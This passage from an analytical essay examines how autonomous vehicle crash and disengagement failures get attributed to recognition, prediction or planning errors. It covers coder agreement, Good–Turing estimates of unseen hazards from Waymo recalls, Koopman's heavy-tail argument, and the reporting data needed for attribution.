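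The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same for every case. That is unlikely for crash narratives, since each company writes its own. In Jang's test, relying on the narratives instead of the recorded points of contact lowered the automated vehicle's share of striking roles from 10.7 to 4.1 percent. The narratives also leave things out. Of 112 crashes with a recorded airbag deployment, at least 20 had a narrative that didn't mention the airbag. If a narrative omits a late detection, a coder can't identify it from the text.

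### How often coders agree

When the true cause of a failure is unknown, researchers can still test whether two people give it the same label, but such tests are rare. *The intercoder agreement when using the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method* (2010) calls this lack of testing a serious shortcoming of crash research. In its own test, seven coders from different European countries classified the same four crash scenarios. Their agreement on contributing factors averaged 83 percent and ranged from 74 to 94 percent.

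Agreement was lower in a larger test. Seacrist et al., in *In-Depth Analysis of Crash Contributing Factors and Potential ADAS Interventions*, had two coders review about 370 crashes from a naturalistic driving study. The coders chose the same critical factor in 73 percent of crashes, but listed exactly the same contributing factors in only 24 percent. When they disagreed on the critical factor, one coder's choice was usually on the other's list of contributing factors, so they mostly saw the same problems but disagreed about which mattered most.

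Even simple questions can divide experts when the text is short. Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Accuracy is Not Agreement*, asked four crash specialists whether each of 50 police narratives described an intersection crash. Pairs of experts agreed about 62.5 percent of the time, when coin flips would have produced 50 percent. (The paper also reports several chance-corrected scores, but they contradict one another.)

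Labels are still uncertain when language models assign them. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) tested six models on coding the manner of each crash, such as front-to-front or angle, from police narratives. All six assigned the same code in only 46 percent of cases.

Khan and colleagues sorted the disengagement descriptions by hand and did not report how often two reviewers agreed. None of these studies tested the label "unrecognized rare object", which requires judging rarity as well as cause.

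Overall agreement could be high even if coders agreed poorly on the rare-object label. Two coders with the sensitivity and specificity from the worked example, making mistakes independently, would agree on 88 percent of all failures, mostly because neither would apply the label to the ordinary ones. They would agree on only a quarter of the failures that at least one of them labeled as rare-object cases.

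Training coders better would help with some of this, but some failures don't have a single right label. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) tested the Level 2 program openpilot in simulation. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software used that information poorly and accelerated into the car. Perception was a cause but not the only one, and an engineer who examined either part alone would have missed the failure.

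### Hazards that no vehicle has met yet

A sample of past failures contains only the kinds of hazard that have already caused one. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good developed from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking work, gives the chance that the next event will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all events)

The chance that the next event will be of a new kind can be estimated as the fraction of events on the list that are the only one of their kind. This is because an event removed from the list and treated as the next to arrive would look new only if no other event on the list were of its kind. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the chance of a new kind the "missing mass", the total probability of everything absent from the sample.

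Waymo's recalls can serve as an illustration. Grouping the two freeway recalls together, the 58 events fall into seven kinds:

| Kind of hazard | Events | Recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes and work zones | 24 | 2 |
| Gates and chains | 16 | 1 |
| School buses | 13 | 1 |
| Towed pickup | 2 | 1 |
| Utility pole | 1 | 1 |
| Flood water | 1 | 1 |
| Manual traffic control | 1 | 1 |

Three kinds appear only once among the 58 events, so the estimated chance that the next event is of a new kind is 3/58, or about 5 percent. Six kinds appear only once among the eight recalls, so the same calculation gives a 75 percent chance that the next recall is of a new kind. Both calculations are correct, but they estimate different things, because a company can have hundreds of school bus violations and still file one recall.

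The recalls break the estimate's assumptions, so neither number is a forecast. The estimate assumes that events are independent, but both contacts with the pickup happened within minutes. It also assumes that the mix of hazards stays constant, but Waymo changed its software after each recall and began driving on freeways partway through. Successful fixes also prevent repeats, so more kinds have only a single event, which raises the estimate. But a company may be slower to file a recall over something that happened once, which would lower it.

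The estimate also depends on how finely one divides objects into kinds. "Debris", for example, could count as one kind or many. Grouping the pole with the gates and chains as "stationary objects" would lower the recall figure from 75 to 50 percent. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same effect when they applied this reasoning to machine learning. When they divided 14 activities in data from wearable motion sensors into 78 states by body tilt and intensity, a larger share of the data fell into states with few examples.

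### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman has argued since 2018 that rare hazards can make up most of the risk even if each one almost never occurs. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), presented at a NASA workshop, makes the argument most clearly, with two invented examples. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developer runs a billion miles of tests.

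| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing everything seen | Very many, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |

When there are many kinds of problems, the vehicle is almost exactly as dangerous after the developer fixes about a thousand of them as it was before. Statisticians call this distribution of problems heavy-tailed because the rare kinds together account for much of the probability.

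A developer could use the Good–Turing estimate to tell which of these two situations it is in. Testing would turn up about 1,000 surprises either way. If there were few kinds of surprise, almost none of the 1,000 would be the only one of its kind found, and the estimate would be close to zero. If there were many kinds, about 99 percent of the surprises would be the only one of their kind found.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) write in *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that a fix may introduce a new fault and that a company can too easily discount each failure as already solved. In a 2026 essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman writes that developers have found that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. He questions whether they can catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable, and thinks doing so is "easily a decade away".

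This is a strong argument against relying on test miles alone, but it doesn't establish that unrecognized objects cause most failures. Koopman's edge cases include familiar things in combinations that change what a driver should do. For example, drivers stop at a stop sign on a pole and then go, but when a construction worker holds the sign, they must wait until the worker turns it around. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and says that any mistake by an automated vehicle is an edge case by definition, unless an equipment defect caused it. Under that definition, the share of failures involving edge cases is close to 100 percent regardless of what crash data show.

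The total risk from rare hazards can be measured without listing them, which is the best reply to the heavy-tail argument. Waymo's two single-vehicle injury crashes in 271.3 million miles are consistent with a long-run rate of at most about one per 38 million miles. That limit holds whether there are 100 kinds of hazardous object or 100,000. It covers only one type of crash, but a heavy tail of strange objects should show up more in that type than in any other.

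In his example, Koopman also treats each kind of surprise as a separate problem with a separate fix. But software that brakes for any solid object in its path doesn't need to have encountered a sofa before to stop for one. Many of the failures that companies have had to explain also involved familiar things. Tech Brew (2026) reports that the industry doesn't count many robotaxi mishaps, such as those with school buses, as edge cases because the situations are relatively common.

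A company could also argue that it will monitor near misses and respond before similar cases cause serious harm. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes this approach and points out that it must allow for edge cases that affect many vehicles at once, as the San Francisco power outage later did. The approach also works only for hazards that cause a near miss before they cause serious harm, and most hazards in the example with 100,000 kinds would not.

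For injury crashes on city streets, the measured rates are more convincing than an assumed distribution, but the case is weaker for fatal crashes. If rare hazards together killed someone once every 100 million miles on average, there would be about a 7 percent chance of no such death in 271 million miles. Those miles also provide little evidence about freeways, and the vehicles had help from remote staff.

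### How companies' choices lower the observed share

A company can lower its rate of missed objects by reducing either the failure rate per encounter or the number of encounters. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) calculates the rate from the same two factors. The next table uses invented numbers to show how three common practices change the observed share without changing how likely the software is to miss a rare object it hasn't encountered before.

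| Practice | Rare-object failures | Other failures | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Fix each hazard after its first event (12 kinds) | 12 | 180 | 6.3% |
| Avoid roads with half of the rare encounters | 10 | 180 | 5.3% |
| Remote staff prevent half of the failures | 10 | 180 | 5.3% |
| All three | 3 | 180 | 1.6% |

The last row assumes the three effects multiply. In practice, they would also prevent some other failures, so the share would fall less.

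All three are sensible safety measures, and Waymo has used each of them. Its suspension of freeway trips in November 2026 removed a group of failures from its record without changing what the software could recognize. A fix can do the same, such as adding a hard road edge to the map beside one pole.

Remote help removes some recognition failures more easily than others. It works only if the vehicle detects that it needs help, and Koopman notes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A car can request help when it is uncertain about a shape in the road, but it won't if it misses the object entirely.

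Remote assistance can also change which cause a failure is assigned to. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes a robotaxi in Austin that, on January 12, 2026, asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. One coder could label this a human error, while another could label it a recognition failure because the software couldn't answer the question on its own.

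### The minimum record for assigning a cause

Six pieces of information would let an outsider sort most failures into recognition, prediction and planning. The Tempe crash shows what each looks like in practice:

| Item | What it helps establish | In the Tempe crash |
|---|---|---|
| Object type, as a person identifies it | Whether the object was rare | Pedestrian pushing a bicycle |
| Time of first detection | Whether the software missed it or detected it late | 5.6 seconds before impact |
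| Class history | Whether the label was wrong or unstable | Vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, in changing order |
| Predicted path | Whether the forecast was wrong | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| Planned action | Whether the response was wrong | None until 1.5 seconds before impact |
| Counterfactual replay | Which correction would have prevented the crash | Uber's replay changed several functions at once |

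A person has to identify the object type from the recording, because the software's own label may be the error. The replay simulates the same scene with one function corrected at a time, which applies the counterfactual test directly.

Current rules require very little of this information. The federal crash form covers only the first of the six items, and only as a broad category. California's form for stalled vehicles covers none of them. The state's hard-braking reports, which cover only testing, give the software's label for the object rather than what the object actually was.

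The proposed changes to reporting would help only in part. Besides splitting detection errors by moving and static obstacles, Khan and colleagues want future disengagement reports to separate prediction errors for cars from those for pedestrians, and long-term planning errors from immediate ones. That would be a clear improvement, but companies would still choose the category without showing the supporting data. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy*, a British proposal, would record why a collision occurred, how severe it was, and which road users were involved.

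An industry proposal would make attribution harder in one respect. In a public comment titled *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, Marsh (2026), the chief executive of Robo Shepherd, asks the agency to count only events that the automated system contributed to, failed to prevent or could have mitigated. This would exclude the many crashes in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi. But somebody would have to judge the system's contribution before deciding whether to report the event, and the definition lists perception, decision-making, steering and braking together without distinguishing which of them failed.

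Developers already have much of the necessary data, as Waymo's simulations and Uber's crash records show. Collecting enough cases would not take long. NHTSA expects companies to report 5,425 crashes each year. If the automated vehicle does the striking in about 11 percent of them, as in the agency's earlier data, one year would supply roughly 600 such crashes, well over the 240 needed to distinguish 5 percent from 10 percent.
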